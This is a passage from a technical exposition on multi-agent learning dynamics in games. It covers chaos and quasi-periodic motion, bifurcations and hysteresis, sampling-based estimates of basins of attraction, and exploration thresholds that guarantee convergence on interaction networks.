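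| Discount factor | Motion |
|---|---|
| 0 | a closed loop within each situation |
| 0.5 | quasi-periodic, on a torus |
| 0.95 | chaotic |

At γ = 0, each situation has its own conserved quantity, like each pair of agents above, and its strategies repeat exactly in a closed loop. If the two loops differ in size, the joint path across both situations can already lie on a torus.

When the future counts, showing heads has a second effect, because it changes the situation. Let V₁ and V₂ be the first agent's expected future rewards in the two situations, and x₁ and x₂ its probabilities of heads there. Repeating the calculation for D, with the actor's learning speed set to 1, gives

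dD/dt = γ(V₂ − V₁)(x₁ − x₂)

This is zero at γ = 0, but at any higher γ, D can rise and fall even though the agents' rewards still add up to the same total in every round. A constant total is therefore not enough to conserve D once actions have lasting consequences.

Making agents more far-sighted can make their joint behaviour chaotic and therefore less predictable. Geng and colleagues tested for chaos by shifting the starting point by 0.001. When the discount factor γ was 0 or 0.5, the shifted path stayed indistinguishable from the original, but at 0.95 the two gradually separated. At 0.95, simulated agents also drifted away from the path that the equations predicted, because chaos amplifies random noise. The largest Lyapunov exponent is further evidence of chaos, since it is zero up to a critical discount factor and positive above it.

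Geng and colleagues report that the even mixture attracts play for any positive η, and their ten simulated paths from random starts all converge to it. They explain this with a theorem that entropy regularisation adds a constant term, proportional to η, to the rate at which volume shrinks. The theorem supports the result but doesn't prove it, since the dynamics of forgetting agents in rock-paper-scissors also shrink volume and can still be chaotic.

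**The prisoner's dilemma in two situations.** Cooperating costs an agent c and gives the other agent a benefit of b₁ in a prosperous situation or b₂ in a degraded one, where b₁ > b₂ > c. If both agents cooperate, the next round is prosperous. If either defects, it is degraded. Without entropy regularisation, up to three outcomes are stable:

| Outcome | Stable if |
|---|---|
| Both always defect | always |
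| Both cooperate only while prosperous | γ > c/b₁ |
| Both always cooperate | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) |

The second condition is that cooperating in the prosperous situation is worth more than defecting. Continued cooperation is worth (b₁ − c)/(1 − γ). Defecting earns b₁ once and nothing afterwards, because both agents then defect in the degraded situation. Cooperation is therefore worth more exactly when γb₁ > c. This outcome resembles grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects for ever.

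Agents who always cooperate must also be willing to give up c in the degraded situation. Doing so returns them to the prosperous situation one round earlier, which is worth γ(b₁ − b₂). If the two situations are equally good, this incentive disappears and unconditional cooperation is never stable, but the grim-trigger outcome still can be.

For example, with c = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1.5, the thresholds for γ are 1/3 and 2/3. Agents with γ = 0.2 always end up defecting. At γ = 0.5 there are two stable outcomes, and at γ = 0.9 there are three. Far-sightedness increases the number of stable outcomes here but does not produce chaos. Even very patient agents end up defecting if they rarely cooperate at the start.

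In the simulations by Geng and colleagues, a moderate amount of entropy regularisation removed this trap. Random exploration raised cooperation from a low level to an intermediate one, from which the agents learned to reach the cooperative outcome. Every starting point then led to this outcome, though the agents still defected occasionally as a result of the regularisation. With too much regularisation, the agents acted almost at random.

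## Finding out when the starting point decides the outcome

In a game with several stable outcomes, such as the actor-critic prisoner's dilemma above, one has to find all of them, locate the boundaries between their basins of attraction, and estimate how often realistic starting points fall in each basin.

### One resting point becomes two

Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is the earlier coordination game with half the incentive to match. With x and y as the probabilities of heads, the Q-learning dynamics are

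dx/dt = x(1 − x)[2y − 1 − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

and the same equation with x and y exchanged. Halving the incentive also halves the critical T found earlier: the eigenvalues at the even mixture are now −T + 1/2 and −T − 1/2, so it attracts play when T is above 1/2. Below 1/2 it repels play along the diagonal x = y, and two new QRE appear, one favouring heads and one favouring tails. Both satisfy T ln(x/(1 − x)) = 2x − 1, which gives these values:

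| T | Probability of the favoured action |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.49 | 62% |
| 0.45 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

At T = 0.25 the eigenvalues at each new QRE are about −0.21 and −0.29, so both equilibria are stable. The line x + y = 1 separates their basins of attraction, as it does without exploration. Q-learners that begin with equal estimates for heads and tails start on this line, so chance differences in their first rewards decide which equilibrium they reach.

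This smooth split is a pitchfork bifurcation. Kianercy and Galstyan show that it is the exception among coordination games, because it occurs only when the two outcomes are exactly balanced.

### When one match pays more

Now let a match on heads pay 2 and a match on tails still pay 1. Both agents play heads with the same probability at every QRE, and the condition becomes T ln(x/(1 − x)) = 3x − 1. This can't be solved for x with a formula, but it is easy to solve for T:

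T = (3x − 1)/ln(x/(1 − x))

Plotting T against x shows every QRE, including the unstable ones. The plot has two separate pieces. The piece with x above 1/2 has one QRE for every positive T, and it favours heads. On the piece with x below 1/3, T rises from zero to a maximum of about 0.321 at x = 0.122, then falls back to zero. For each positive T below the maximum, this piece has two QRE. The one with the smaller x is the stable tails outcome, and the other is unstable. The two merge at the maximum and vanish above it, which is a saddle-node bifurcation, or fold.

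Suppose the agents have settled on tails at T = 0.25. The table shows their probability of heads as T rises slowly to 0.33 and then falls back to 0.25.

| T | On the way up | On the way down |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4% | 99.97% |
| 0.30 | 6.2% | 99.9% |
| 0.32 | 10.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.33 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Once the tails outcome has vanished, play moves to the only remaining QRE, the heads outcome. Restoring T to 0.25 makes the tails outcome stable again, but the agents are now in the heads basin and stay there. This dependence on past parameter values is called hysteresis. Changing T alone would not bring the agents back to tails, because the heads outcome is stable at every T.

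The critical T depends on how much the payoffs for the two matches differ. It is 0.437 if a match on heads has a payoff of 1.1, and 0.239 if the payoff is 5. As the two payoffs become equal, the critical T approaches 1/2, where the pitchfork occurs. Kianercy and Galstyan identify this point as a cusp, where two lines of folds meet.

### Which outcome survives exploration

In this example, the jump roughly doubles the agents' payoff. But the outcome that remains at high exploration isn't always the better one. When both agents face the same payoffs, it is the risk-dominant outcome, whose action does better against an opponent choosing at random.

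Leonardos and Piliouras use a Stag Hunt to show how temporary exploration can change the outcome. Two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter 2. Against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, hunting hare earns 1.75 on average and hunting stag earns 1.5. If both agents explore at the same rate T, the stag outcome disappears when T reaches about 0.36. Agents that have settled on stag and then go through a period of high exploration switch to hare, and they keep hunting hare after exploration stops. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that enough exploration by a single agent can cause such a switch. Across games of this kind, the switch can raise or lower payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor.

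If the agents prefer different matches, which match survives also depends on how much each agent explores. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) gives an example in which a match on heads gives the first agent a payoff of 10 and the second 2, while a match on tails gives them 5 and 4. The second agent's exploration rate stays at 2. The first agent starts at a rate of 1 and plays heads 5% of the time. If its rate is raised above about 1.5 and then returned to 1, the agent ends up playing heads 99.7% of the time.

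The outcome would reverse if the second agent's exploration rate were below 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. While the first agent plays almost at random, the second leans towards tails, the match it prefers. The first agent does better with heads only if the second plays heads more than a third of the time, and at rates below 1.44 the second plays heads less often than that. So as the first agent's exploration falls again, it follows the second towards tails. Leonardos and Piliouras saw this sensitivity in simulations of a similar game, where the same exploration schedule for one agent led to different outcomes depending on the other agent's schedule.

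Changing payoffs, like changing exploration rates, can push play over a fold. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010) point out in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* that multiplying an agent's payoffs by a constant has the same effect on the QRE as dividing its T by that constant. A temporary tax that halves payoffs therefore acts like a doubling of T, and its effect on behaviour can continue after the tax ends.

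Counting Nash equilibria is also not a safe way to count outcomes. Kianercy and Galstyan show that a game with a single Nash equilibrium can have three QRE when the agents explore at different rates. Suppose the first agent always does better with heads, by 1.1 if the second plays heads and by 0.1 if it plays tails. The second agent explores hardly at all and prefers heads only if the first plays heads more than 80% of the time. At T = 0.3 for the first agent, two outcomes support themselves:

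- If the second agent plays tails, the first plays heads 58% of the time, so the second continues to play tails.
- If the second agent plays heads, the first plays heads 97.5% of the time, so the second continues to play heads.

Both outcomes exist when the first agent's T is between about 0.07 and 0.79. Only the second corresponds to the Nash equilibrium.

### Tracing the boundary

The boundary between two basins usually consists of the paths that run into an unstable fixed point. When agents don't explore, a conserved quantity can give the boundary's exact position. Panageas and Piliouras (2014) use this method in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* for a Stag Hunt that has the same replicator paths as the game with payoffs 2 and 1.

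Let s and t be the two agents' probabilities of tails. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio of s²(1 − s) to t²(1 − t) stays constant along every path. At the mixed equilibrium, s = t = 2/3, the ratio is 1, so it must also be 1 on every path that leads there. This leaves two curves. One is the diagonal s = t, along which play moves away from the equilibrium. The other is the boundary:

s + t = s² + st + t²

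The heads side covers (9 + 2√3π)/27 of the square, or about 0.736. If all starting strategies are equally likely, 73.6% of pairs end on heads and 26.4% on tails.

With exploration the ratio is no longer constant, but a computer can trace the boundary by starting very close to the unstable QRE, displaced along the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue, and running the equations backwards in time. In games with more dimensions, it is easier to take one starting point from each basin and repeatedly test the midpoint between them. Twenty halvings locate a point on the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance.

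The boundary can move a long way before an outcome disappears. For agents that start with identical strategies, it lies at a 33% probability of heads when T is 0, 23.5% when T is 0.25 and 18.5% when T is 0.3. At T = 0.3, agents in the tails outcome still play tails 94% of the time, so their behaviour hardly shows how much closer the boundary has moved to that outcome.

### A cycle and a fixed point as alternatives

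The competing outcomes so far have been fixed points. Paarporn (2023), in *The madness of people*, describes a system in which one of them is a limit cycle. Members of a large population either conserve a shared resource (cooperate) or overuse it (defect). Let x be the share who cooperate and n the level of the resource, from 0 to 1:

dx/dt = 1/(1 + exp(−βg)) − x

dn/dt = 0.5 n(1 − n)(1.8x − 1)

Here g is the payoff advantage of cooperating, and the sensitivity β corresponds to 1/T. The first equation is logit learning, a smoothed version of best-response dynamics. In the second, the resource recovers only while more than about 56% of people cooperate.

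When the resource is full, defecting always has the higher payoff. When it is empty, g equals 2x − 0.5, so cooperating has the higher payoff if more than a quarter of the others cooperate. This can produce a cycle in which agents overuse the resource when it is abundant and cooperate again once it is scarce.

| Sensitivity β | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.37 to 5.68 | settles with the resource partly full |
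| 6 | stable cycle |
| 7.75 | stable cycle or collapse, depending on the start |
| 8 | collapse |

In the collapsed state, the resource is empty and only about 3% of people cooperate. This fixed point arises from a fold like the one in the coordination game, because people also face a coordination game when the resource is empty. From the tangency condition, the fold occurs at a sensitivity of about 7.18. The cycle begins at a Hopf bifurcation at 5.68 and disappears near 7.84, so both the cycle and the collapsed state are stable between 7.18 and 7.84.

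At a sensitivity of 7.75, collapse is stable, but a cycle is also possible. An analyst might miss the cycle by testing only the fixed points, or miss the collapse by simulating only from a moderate starting point. The system also shows hysteresis. If sensitivity rises to 8 and then returns to 7.5, the population remains collapsed, even though a cycle is again possible.

The position of the Hopf bifurcation has been proved, but Paarporn uses simulations as evidence that the cycles attract play. Paarporn also conjectures that the cycle ends when it is wide enough to touch the basin of the collapsed state.

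### Estimating basin sizes

In most systems nobody can calculate the basins exactly, so the practical method is to sample them.

1. Choose a distribution of starting points that represents how the agents will really start.
2. Draw N starting points from it and run each one until its long-run behaviour is clear.
3. Group the runs by that behaviour, counting cycles and irregular motion as well as fixed points.
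4. For each group, report its share p of the runs with the standard error √(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error for a basin of 73.6% is 3.1 percentage points with 200 runs and 1.4 points with 1,000. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) notes that this error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, although each run takes longer in a larger system. Sampling is therefore still practical for systems with many agents, whose basins would be impossible to map.

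If all the runs end in the same place, the formula gives an error of zero, which is clearly too low. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) uses the Agresti–Coull correction, which for 95% confidence adds about two imaginary runs that reach the outcome and two that don't. If 200 out of 200 runs reach one outcome, the corrected estimate is 99.0%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Small basins are easy to miss. The chance of missing a basin that covers 1% of the starting points is 37% with 100 runs and 0.7% with 500.

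The choice of starting points often matters more than the number of runs. In the game with payoffs 2 and 1, over a quarter of all starting points lead to tails under replicator dynamics. But agents that start by playing both actions equally often always reach heads, because the even mixture is well inside the basin of attraction for heads. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) distinguishes between sampling all possible starting points, which helps to find every outcome, and sampling only those that can occur in practice. It draws 100 to 1,000 starting points for each range of parameter values and varies the parameters at random within the range, which is useful if their true values are uncertain.

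Schultz (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, finds that sampling still gives meaningful results when the boundary between basins is fractal. Sampling becomes unreliable for riddled basins, in which every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome. Tiny numerical errors can then send a run to the wrong outcome, and doing more runs doesn't fix this.

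If learning itself is random, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes in different runs. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) replaces the basin with the probability of ending in a given set of states. The sampling procedure and the error formula stay the same.

### Sweeping a parameter up and down

Running the agents from random starting points shows which outcomes exist at one parameter value, while sweeping the parameter shows where those outcomes appear and vanish. In a sweep, the experimenter lets the agents settle, changes the parameter by a small step, lets them continue from their current state, and repeats this to the end of the range and back. If the two directions give different results at the same parameter value, there is probably more than one stable outcome there.

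The sweep has to be slow, because play recovers more slowly as it approaches a fold. In the tails outcome, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 0.18 at T = 0.25, but only 0.03 at T = 0.32. If the parameter changes faster than play can follow, the upward and downward sweeps will give different results even in a system with a single outcome. Repeating both sweeps at half the speed tests for this, because a gap caused only by lag will shrink.

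A sweep can show no gap even when the game has two outcomes. A sweep that starts from the heads outcome follows the same path up and down and never reaches the tails outcome. In the game with equal payoffs, the agents can also return by chance to the side they came from. It is therefore best to find the outcomes from random starting points first, then run a separate sweep from each outcome.

### Cooperation among ten thousand learners

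In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report bistability in a much larger system, a square grid of 10,000 Q-learning agents. Each agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two agents score 1 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator scores 1 + b and the cooperator scores −b, so b measures the temptation to defect.

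Each agent also has a reputation between 0 and 1 that rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects. Reputation changes the reward that agents learn from, but not the payoffs of the game. An agent's reward is mostly its own payoff when its neighbourhood has a low reputation, and mostly the average payoff of its neighbours when that reputation is high.

For b up to 0.42, the population can reach full cooperation. At b = 0.47, with reputation changing by 0.5 per action, some runs end with almost no cooperation and others with about 80%. Runs at the same settings differ only in their random initial conditions and chance events during learning.

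An approximate theory by Zhao and colleagues suggests why both outcomes sustain themselves. In this theory, cooperating raises an agent's reward when the average reputation in its neighbourhood is above 4b/(1 + 5b), which is 0.56 at b = 0.47. Clusters of cooperators have reputations above this threshold, which makes cooperation more attractive to agents at their edges, while isolated cooperators are below it. Whether the population cooperates depends on whether some clusters survive long enough to grow. The theory also produces different curves when b rises and when it falls, but Zhao and colleagues ran this sweep on the approximate equations, not on the simulated agents.

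A single run at b = 0.47 could lead someone to conclude either that reputation sustains cooperation or that it fails completely. Run length also matters. Near the transition, cooperation can drop almost to zero and recover only after about 100,000 steps, so someone who stopped earlier would mistake a temporary state for the final one.

Averaging over runs does not solve the problem, because the average can be an outcome that no run reaches. If half the runs ended near zero and half near 80%, the average would be about 40%. Similarly, pairs in the game with payoffs 2 and 1 earn 1.74 each on average over random starting points, but every pair ends up earning either 2 or 1. Such an average is a reasonable forecast for someone running many independent systems, but not for someone running only one.

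Zhao and colleagues avoid this mistake near the transition by plotting the distribution of final cooperation levels, which has two separate peaks. They use at least 20 runs for each result. Twenty runs are enough to reveal two common outcomes, but if the true split were even, the estimated share of each would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Twenty runs would also miss an outcome that occurs in one run out of ten 12% of the time.

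## Working out what the interaction network changes

In most systems, an agent's payoff depends on only a few others. In a network polymatrix game, each pair of linked agents plays a two-player game, and an agent's total payoff is the sum over its links. The network determines which agents are affected when one changes its strategy, so changing the network can change whether the agents converge or cycle, even if the game on each link stays the same.

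### Rivals and partners in a triangle

*Three Body Problems in Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Nagarajan, Mohamed and Piliouras, 2018) studies the smallest network that contains a loop. Its three agents have two actions each and follow replicator dynamics, and each link carries either a zero-sum game or a coordination game. The paper finds neither tori nor chaos in any arrangement of these games.

| Zero-sum links | Long-run play | Basis |
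|---|---|---|
| 0 | settles, typically on pure actions | proof |
| 1 | closed loops or settling, depending on the stakes | proof that chaos is impossible, simulations for the rest |
| 2 | settles, or approaches a cycle along the edges | simulations |
| 3 | closed loops if an interior equilibrium exists, otherwise drift to the boundary | proof |

With three coordination games, the total payoff rises along every path, just as the common payoff did with two agents.

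The other cases are easier to follow in log-odds. Let z₁ be the log-odds that agent 1 shows heads, and let X₁ = 2x₁ − 1 be its lean towards heads, which runs from −1 to 1. If an agent wants to match a neighbour for stakes of 1, the neighbour's lean X raises the agent's log-odds at the rate 2X. If it wants to differ, the rate is −2X. Take three zero-sum games in which agent 1 wants to match both others, agent 3 wants to differ from both, and agent 2 wants to match agent 3 but differ from agent 1:

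dz₁/dt = 2X₂ + 2X₃

dz₂/dt = −2X₁ + 2X₃

dz₃/dt = −2X₁ − 2X₂

The right-hand sides show that z₂ − z₁ − z₃ never changes. The divergence D from equilibrium is constant too, as in every zero-sum network with an interior equilibrium. These two conserved quantities confine play in the three-dimensional space to a curve, so play repeats exactly from every mixed starting point that is not an equilibrium.

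This regularity depends on a coincidence in the payoffs. Suppose that when agents 2 and 3 both show heads, agent 2 wins 1.1 points instead of 1 and agent 3 loses 1.1. Then z₂ − 1.025z₁ − z₃ rises by 0.1 per unit of time, so at least one agent's log-odds must grow without limit, and play moves to the boundary. For triangles, this settles the case that the recurrence theorem for zero-sum networks left open.

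If only agents 2 and 3 are rivals and both coordinate with agent 1, a combination of log-odds is again constant when an interior equilibrium exists. The other conserved quantity is now D₂ + D₃ − D₁, where Dᵢ is agent i's part of D. All three parts can grow together, so conserving this quantity doesn't keep play away from the edges. But play still moves on a two-dimensional surface, where the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos. Bounded motion there can only approach a fixed point, a closed orbit, or a set of fixed points joined by paths.

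Which of these happens depends on the stakes. If the coordination games have stakes c and the zero-sum game has stakes s, the eigenvalues at the even mixture are 0 and ±√(2c² − s²). Play near this mixture circles if s is more than about 1.41 times c and moves away otherwise. In simulations by Nagarajan and colleagues, play ran in loops when s was five times c and settled on the boundary when the stakes were equal. Sharing a partner can therefore stop two rivals from circling, even if they would circle forever on their own.

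In the remaining arrangement, agents 2 and 3 coordinate with each other and both play a zero-sum game against agent 1. With stakes of 1 in the zero-sum games and c in the coordination game, the eigenvalues at the even mixture are −c and, for small c, c/2 ± 1.41i. Agents 2 and 3 therefore become more alike, while the pair's spiral against agent 1 widens. Each partner is slow to switch because switching alone would break their match, and this delay makes the pair overshoot a little more each time around. At c = 0.2, the simulated agents approached a cycle along the edges, with agents 2 and 3 moving in unison. At c = 5, play settled. The payoffs suggest the change comes at c = 1, because above this value neither partner gains by breaking the match, whatever agent 1 does.

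### When each agent responds to only one other

*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) rules out chaos in connected networks of any size if every agent has two actions and a payoff that depends on at most one other agent. The payoffs are otherwise unrestricted. The result covers all smooth follow-the-regularised-leader rules, including the replicator, and limits long-run behaviour to the same few patterns as in two dimensions. Jordan's game meets the conditions, as does every two-agent game with two actions each.

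The proof combines the shape of the network with an older theorem:

1. Draw an arrow to each agent from the one that affects it. A connected network of this kind contains at most one closed ring. All the other agents follow the ring, directly or through other followers. If there is no ring, everyone follows a single agent whom nobody affects.
2. In the ring, the gap between an agent's two scores changes at a rate that depends only on the previous agent's strategy. A higher probability of heads there always pushes the gap in the same direction.
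3. A theorem of Mallet-Paret and Smith shows that such a ring, however long, has only the long-run patterns that are possible in a plane.
4. A follower accumulates payoffs that depend on its leader. If the leader's strategy repeats, the follower's score gap either repeats with the same period or drifts away without limit. Followers therefore can't add chaos.

The theorem in step 3 also holds when an agent's rate of change depends on its own score gap. Exploration adds a term of this kind, −Tz, so Q-learning dynamics on a ring cannot be chaotic either. For example, in a three-agent ring from *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, play followed a limit cycle near the edges at low exploration and settled at a fixed point at higher exploration.

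Whether play in a ring cycles or settles depends on how many agents want to differ from the previous one. If this number is even, all the agents can be satisfied at once, and pure equilibria exist. If it is odd, following their preferences around the ring leads to a contradiction, so no pure equilibrium exists. Suppose the number is odd and each agent earns 1 when it succeeds and 0 otherwise, as in Jordan's game. In a ring of N agents, the equilibrium in which each agent plays both actions with equal probability then attracts nearby play under Q-learning when T exceeds ½cos(π/N).

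| Agents in the ring | Critical T |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.45 |
| very many | approaches 0.5 |

Longer rings need more exploration, but T = 0.5 is enough for any length. With an even number of differing agents, the critical value is 0.5 at every length. Below that value, play moves towards one of two matched patterns instead of circling.

Czechowski and Piliouras simulated a ring of four replicator agents in which two want to match and two want to differ. Closed orbits exist, but play stays on them only if opposite agents start with identical strategies. Almost every other start led to a pure equilibrium, where the agents earn 4 in total, compared with 0 at the mixed equilibrium. In a ring of five agents who all want to differ, play approached a cycle along the edges of the strategy space. Under a mild condition on the payoffs, the time-averaged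 total payoff in such rings is at least as high as at the worst Nash equilibrium, whether or not play settles.

When agents have more connections, limiting each to two actions no longer prevents chaos. Czechowski and Piliouras reproduce a chaotic system of three agents with two actions each, in which every agent affects every other. Each agent's own mixture also affects what its actions earn, as it can when an agent represents a whole population. The example therefore breaks the one-influence condition in two ways, and does not show that links between agents alone would be enough to produce chaos.

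### Rock-paper-scissors with a third agent

In simulations, the paths of two agents playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with ties worth zero, all lay on tori. Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte (2020), in *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks*, added a third agent and let every pair play. Paths starting near the even mixture were still quasi-periodic, but they found chaotic paths farther from it, with a positive largest Lyapunov exponent.

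D is constant in this triangle too, but that removes only one of the joint state's six dimensions. Griffin and colleagues compare the system to a double pendulum, which swings regularly when released near its resting position and chaotically when released far from it. They found the same contrast with four agents.

They also prove that in some games play never circulates, whatever the network. If every linked pair of agents plays the same symmetric two-action game, where both agents face the same payoff table, the eigenvalues at every fixed point are real and play settles. Such a game always has a potential, and the sum of the potentials over all links is a potential for the whole network. Matching pennies is not symmetric, because one agent wants to match and the other wants to differ.

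The network still affects where play settles. If the agents want to differ from their neighbours, two linked agents cannot both keep mixing at a stable outcome. Griffin and colleagues simulated this game on the well-known karate club friendship network. Most members ended on pure actions, and the few who kept mixing had no links to one another.

### Random games with many agents

Results for hand-picked games may not hold for typical ones, so some researchers draw the payoffs at random. Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer did this in 2013 for two agents with many actions. According to a summary by Sanders and colleagues, agents that forgot quickly and had strongly opposed payoffs settled at a unique fixed point. Agents with long memories cycled or became chaotic when their payoffs were less opposed, and could settle at any of many fixed points when they shared interests.

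Sanders and colleagues extended the analysis to p agents, with each agent's payoff depending on what all of them do. If the agents' payoffs are uncorrelated, a unique fixed point is stable only when the exploration rate T exceeds √(e(p − 1)), in units scaled to the spread of the payoffs. This threshold is 1.6 for two agents, 4.9 for ten and 11.5 for fifty. At any given exploration rate, the fixed point therefore becomes unstable if there are enough agents.

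Even zero-sum payoffs do not prevent this. Two agents in a zero-sum game converge at any positive T, but with three or more agents the critical T is positive. The convergence proof for zero-sum networks does not apply to these larger games, because they do not split into separate two-player games. Any two-player game, even one in which learning does not converge, becomes a three-player zero-sum game if one adds an agent whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two.

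The formula is exact only when the number of actions is very large. Sanders and colleagues could simulate 50 actions with two agents but only four actions with five agents, because the payoff table grows quickly with the number of agents. In the five-agent simulations, play became stable at a somewhat lower T than the theory predicts.

Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, repeated the calculation for networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours and plays a separate random game with each. Their stability condition depends on the number of neighbours but not on the total number of agents. For uncorrelated payoffs, the critical T is √(e·n), where n is the number of neighbours, which is the formula for fully connected games with n in place of p − 1. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so the critical T is 2.3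 for a ring of any size.

Their simulations gave the same result. Adding agents raised the stability boundary in a fully connected network but left it unchanged in a ring. In a network version of rock-paper-scissors with payoffs for ties, 50 agents in a ring settled at a T of about 0.3, but 50 fully connected agents needed far more exploration to settle. The boundary turns out to depend on the number of influences on each agent rather than the number of agents. Sanders and colleagues had increased both together.

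### How much exploration is enough

If the payoffs are random, the influences of an agent's neighbours partly cancel, so the critical T grows only as the square root of the number of neighbours. If the game is the same on every link, the influences can add up. A condition based on the divergence D covers this worst case.

Suppose all agents explore at the rate T. Let p now stand for a QRE, let dₖ = xₖ − pₖ be agent k's displacement from it, and let |dₖ| be the length of this displacement. Repeating the earlier calculation of dD/dt without assuming a zero-sum game gives

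dD/dt = Σₖ dₖ·(rₖ(x) − rₖ(p)) − T Σₖ [D(pₖ‖xₖ) + D(xₖ‖pₖ)]

where rₖ lists the rewards of agent k's actions. Exploration always lowers D, so play settles if the payoff part can never outweigh it.

1. Each link contributes two terms to the payoff part, one for each of its agents. For linked agents k and l, they add up to dₖ·M dₗ, where M is agent k's payoff matrix plus the transpose of agent l's.
2. In a zero-sum game the two matrices cancel and M is zero. In general, M measures how far the two agents' payoffs fail to cancel. Let δ be the largest factor by which M can lengthen a vector, on any link. The link then contributes at most δ|dₖ||dₗ|.
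3. Added up over all links, the contributions come to at most ½δρ Σₖ|dₖ|², where ρ is the spectral radius. The factor ½ arises because the adjacency matrix lists every link twice.
4. The exploration part is at least T Σₖ|dₖ|², because the logarithm of a probability changes at least as fast as the probability itself.
5. If T > ½δρ, D therefore falls everywhere except at p. Play reaches p from every mixed start, and there can be no other QRE.

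*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* gives the condition in this form. Leonte and colleagues give T > δρ, which is also valid but twice as strict because their proof bounds the two directions of each link separately and adds the results.

In rock-paper-scissors with tie payoffs of 0.5 and −0.3, the wins and losses on each link cancel, but the ties add up to 0.2. M is therefore 0.2 times the identity matrix, and δ is 0.2. The table applies both conditions to networks of 50 agents. The last column gives δρ/6, which comes from the eigenvalues at the even mixture. When T exceeds this value, play that starts near the even mixture converges to it.

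| Network of 50 agents | ρ | δρ | ½δρ | δρ/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Star | 7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| All linked | 49 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 1.63 |

The figures for the ring are the same for any number of agents above two. The star, in which 49 agents are linked only to a central one, has one link fewer than the ring, but its threshold is 3.5 times as high. The average number of links is therefore a poor guide to the threshold when a few agents have most of them. The networks ranked in the same order in simulations in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*. The exploration that agents needed to converge stayed constant as rings grew, rose in proportion to the number of agents when all were linked, and rose more slowly in stars.

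These conditions are stricter than necessary for the coordination game with a payoff of 1 for matching. Two linked agents have ρ = 1 and δ = 2, so δρ is 2 and ½δρ is 1, but the even mixture becomes the only QRE at T = ½. The remaining gap, between 1 and ½, comes from step 4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on D, shows that the exploration part is at least 2T Σₖ|dₖ|². This lowers the condition to T > ¼δρ, which is exact for this game.

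### Random networks

Often one knows roughly how densely a system is connected but not who is linked to whom. Leonte and colleagues therefore study Erdős–Rényi networks, in which each pair of N agents is linked independently with probability q. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

ρ ≤ (N − 1)q + √(2(N − 1)q(1 − q)L) + ⅔L, with L = ln(2N/ε)

The first term is the average number of neighbours, and the other two allow for chance.

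With 200 agents, q = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, each agent has about 10 neighbours on average. The three terms are about 10, 13 and 6, so the bound is 29. The actual spectral radius of such a network is typically about 11. Most of the bound is therefore a safety margin, but the margin grows slowly with the number of agents. With 20,000 agents and the same average number of neighbours, the bound is about 36.

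Their main theorem states that play converges if T exceeds this bound. The printed statement omits the payoff factor δ, although the two lemmas behind it together require T to exceed δ times the bound. The factor is needed because doubling all payoffs has the same effect as halving T. For the tie payoffs above, restoring δ lowers the requirement from 29 to 5.8. When payoffs are large, the printed condition can be too weak to guarantee convergence. If matching a neighbour is worth 10 points, agents on a network like this still have at least two stable outcomes at T = 30.

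In simulations, Leonte and colleagues found that much less exploration was enough for Q-learning to converge. They ran it for 4,000 rounds and recorded the lowest T at which all 50 runs converged. With the same tie payoffs and q = 0.05, this value stayed below 2.0 even for networks of more than 150 agents. At q = 0.75, play could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents. They saw the same trend in games that their theorem does not cover, where payoffs differ from link to link.

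| Requirement for 200 agents, q = 0.05, δ = 0.2 | T |
|---|---|
| Theorem as printed | 29 |
| With δ restored | 5.8 |
| With the factor ½ as well | 2.9 |
| With the factor ½ and a typical ρ of 11 | 1.1 |

The conditions apply to smooth dynamics, but the simulated agents learned in rounds, so the last figure is not a guarantee for them. In matching pennies, learning in rounds at their rate of 0.1 raises the required T from zero to about 0.23.

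Leonte and colleagues also simulated networks divided into communities. In one simulation, 200 agents formed five communities with different densities of internal links, and agents in different communities were linked with probability 0.1. Over the last 300 rounds, strategies varied less in the sparsely linked communities than in the dense ones. This suggests that agents in sparse parts of a network may need to explore less than the rest, although the theorem requires every agent to meet the same threshold.

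### What failing the condition means

Play can settle well below any of these thresholds. If play doesn't settle at a unique QRE, the condition gives no information about what happens instead, because δ reduces the whole game to one number.

For example, δ is 2 for both the coordination game above and the version of Shapley's game that Leonte and colleagues put on their networks. Yet two agents who explore very little settle in the first and keep circling in the second. In rock-paper-scissors, δ is the same whether the tie payoffs add up to 0.2 or −0.2, although only positive sums led to chaos among forgetting agents.

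Simulations that only test for convergence have the same limitation. Leonte and colleagues classify a run by whether the strategies have stopped changing, so a limit cycle and chaos both count as failures to converge. If a network fails the condition, an analyst still has to use the methods of the previous sections to look for multiple fixed points, attracting cycles and chaos.

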